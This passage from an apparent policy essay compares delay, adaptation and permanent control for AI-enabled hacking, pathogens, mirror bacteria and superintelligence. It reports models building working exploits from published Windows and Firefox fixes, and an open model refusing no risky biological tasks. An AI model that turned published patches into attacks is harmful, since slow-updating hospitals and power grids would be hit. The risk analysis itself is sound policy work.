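Attacks can still do serious damage after a fix is released, because some users are slow to install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had been exploiting. A month later, hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. In June, more than three months after the fix, Russian hackers used the tool in an attack on Ukraine that did over $10 billion of damage, according to *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*.

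However long the head start, a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In June 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model 21 fixes for the core of Windows and asked it to work out attacks on machines that had not installed them. Within 18 hours, the model had built eight attacks that took full control of a computer. SecurityWeek reports that even a well-run organisation typically needs seven days to get a Windows fix to 90% of its machines, and forces the last ones to restart on day 11.

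Mythos Preview was a closed model. By late October, Epoch AI had found that the open-weight GLM 5.3 could do something similar with the Firefox browser, building working attacks from fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

The six or seven months are useful mainly for clearing the backlog of old flaws. Once capable models are freely available, defenders will have only hours or days to install each new fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Phones and browsers that update themselves might be fixed in time. This will be much harder for hospitals and power grids, which Kapoor and Narayanan list among the under-defended systems.

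Defenders keep one lasting advantage if they have access to better models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured AI models' hacking ability by how long the tasks they could complete would take a human. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were also about 5.7 months behind closed ones, so closed models could handle tasks about twice as long. Programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing try to use that lead to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them. In *A year to fix security*, the software developer jyn expects that work to go well but thinks the hard part is getting people to install the fixes.

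### Why a biological threat needs more time

A few months help much less against a pandemic. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was also only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks, and refused none of the risky ones in a safety group's test. Choussat notes that it took about a year of intensive investment to begin producing a working Covid-19 vaccine, and that wide distribution came later.

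If D is twelve months and L is six, defenders need at least six months of warning. Even this is optimistic, because they cannot make a vaccine for a new pathogen until they know what it is. The useful defences are those that work against almost any pathogen, such as masks, clean indoor air and early detection. These take years to build up, so governments would have to start well before the danger was certain.

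Measures that prevent attempted attacks may be quicker. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and governments can make the first two harder to get without restricting AI. Choussat's earlier essay, *AI and Cheap Weapons*, emphasizes knowledge more. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, but its biological weapons failed because its members did not understand what they were working with. An AI system could supply some of that understanding.

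People can measure how much AI advice helps novices do laboratory work. If novices with this advice still fail, restricting supplies and training a few experts to watch for misuse may be enough. If they succeed about as often as experts, the remaining barriers are easy to overcome, and Choussat's worry becomes much more serious.

### When defence cannot keep up

Choussat replies that the case for adaptation depends on whether a technology favours attack over defence. Encryption mostly protects people, but Choussat argues that the government's loss of control over it would have been a disaster if cheap computers had made codes easier to break than to strengthen. Choussat agrees with Toner that restrictions provide time, but calls that time "meaningless unless you use it to actually implement a long term solution". Toner's long-term solution is better defences. Choussat has since argued that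 Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is probably correct and that cheap, extremely destructive weapons would require preventive policing worldwide.

The most worrying example in *AI and Cheap Weapons* is mirror life, meaning bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known organisms use. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so those of humans and most animals and plants might not detect such bacteria. Stockpiling masks would not protect the world's crops from them. In 2024 a group of scientists writing in *Science* recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed they were safe.

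Scher and colleagues give two further reasons not to rely on adaptation. Even if defenders would eventually win, attackers may act before anyone has secured all the important computer systems. Superintelligence might also produce new kinds of weapons. They find it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one would be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

The hacking figures support the first point for slow-moving organisations, though giving defenders the best models early is meant to shorten that gap. The second point is harder to assess. Nobody knows how many dangerous new technologies AI might lead to, or how likely each is to be impossible to defend against. If there were twenty and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Such a weapon would also have to be cheap enough for somebody reckless to build.

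The case for permanent control is strongest where a single failure would be irreversible. Suppose defences stop 99.9% of attacks and there are 100 attempts a year. The chance that at least one gets through is about 10% in a year and 63% over ten years. That is a remarkably good defence against attacks that cut off electricity for a day, but far from adequate against the release of a mirror bacterium.

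### Which threats suit which approach

To show that adaptation is enough, its supporters need evidence that defences can be in use before a capability spreads, and that society could recover from the attacks that still succeed. A plan to secure hospitals, for example, is weak evidence until the hospitals have carried it out.

Supporters of permanent control have to identify a threat that defences can't handle. They also have to show that the control would work, because a technology can be impossible both to defend against and to contain. The control, including the monitoring it needs, should also do less harm than the attacks it prevents.

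| Threat | Could defences be ready in time? | Could society recover from a failure? | Most suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted hacking | Often, where updates are fast | Usually, though people could die | Short delay and adaptation |
| Novices making a known pathogen | Partly, with early warning | Probably, at terrible cost | Longer delay, with lasting controls on DNA and equipment |
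| Mirror bacteria | Probably not | Perhaps never | Permanent ban on the laboratory work |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | Nobody knows how | Perhaps never | A halt until it can be made safe |

In the two biological cases, the lasting control can apply to physical work instead of AI. Bernardi and colleagues would call this an avoidance measure. It would probably intrude on far fewer people than a permanent limit on AI models. However, it would have to cover every country with suitable laboratories, and cheaper equipment could weaken it.

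The last row also shows that Toner's disagreement with Scher and colleagues is narrower than it may seem. Toner objects to permanent controls meant to prevent misuse, while Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they fear AI systems that nobody controls. Toner does not recommend relying on adaptation for that danger either.

### From a temporary control to a permanent one

A temporary control can help prepare for a permanent one. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the NPT as lacking both wide membership and effective verification at first. The treaty ran for 25 years before its members made it permanent. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds stricter limits as political support grows. For example, records of who owns AI chips would help with a short delay now and with inspections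 later.

Combining short-term limits with adaptation works only if governments keep the option of permanent controls in the meantime. Nobody can recall published model weights, and the number of unmonitored chips grows each year. A government that plans to adapt to hacking but prevent something worse would therefore need to decide early which abilities it would never allow in open models.

People can also mistake a temporary control for a permanent one. A ban on exports or open releases may seem to work while rivals are still catching up. If officials take this as proof that the danger is contained, they have less reason to pay for defences, and the damage is greater when the capability arrives. Toner finds the same confusion in the AI debate. Many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want a delay of a year or two, but they make it sound like permanent surveillance,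 which is what their opponents then argue against.

Governments could reduce the confusion by publishing an estimate of how long each restriction will hold and a measure of defenders' progress, such as the share of hospitals able to install an urgent fix within a week. If the estimated time was shrinking faster than that share was rising, officials would know that the restriction was going to stop working before defenders were ready.
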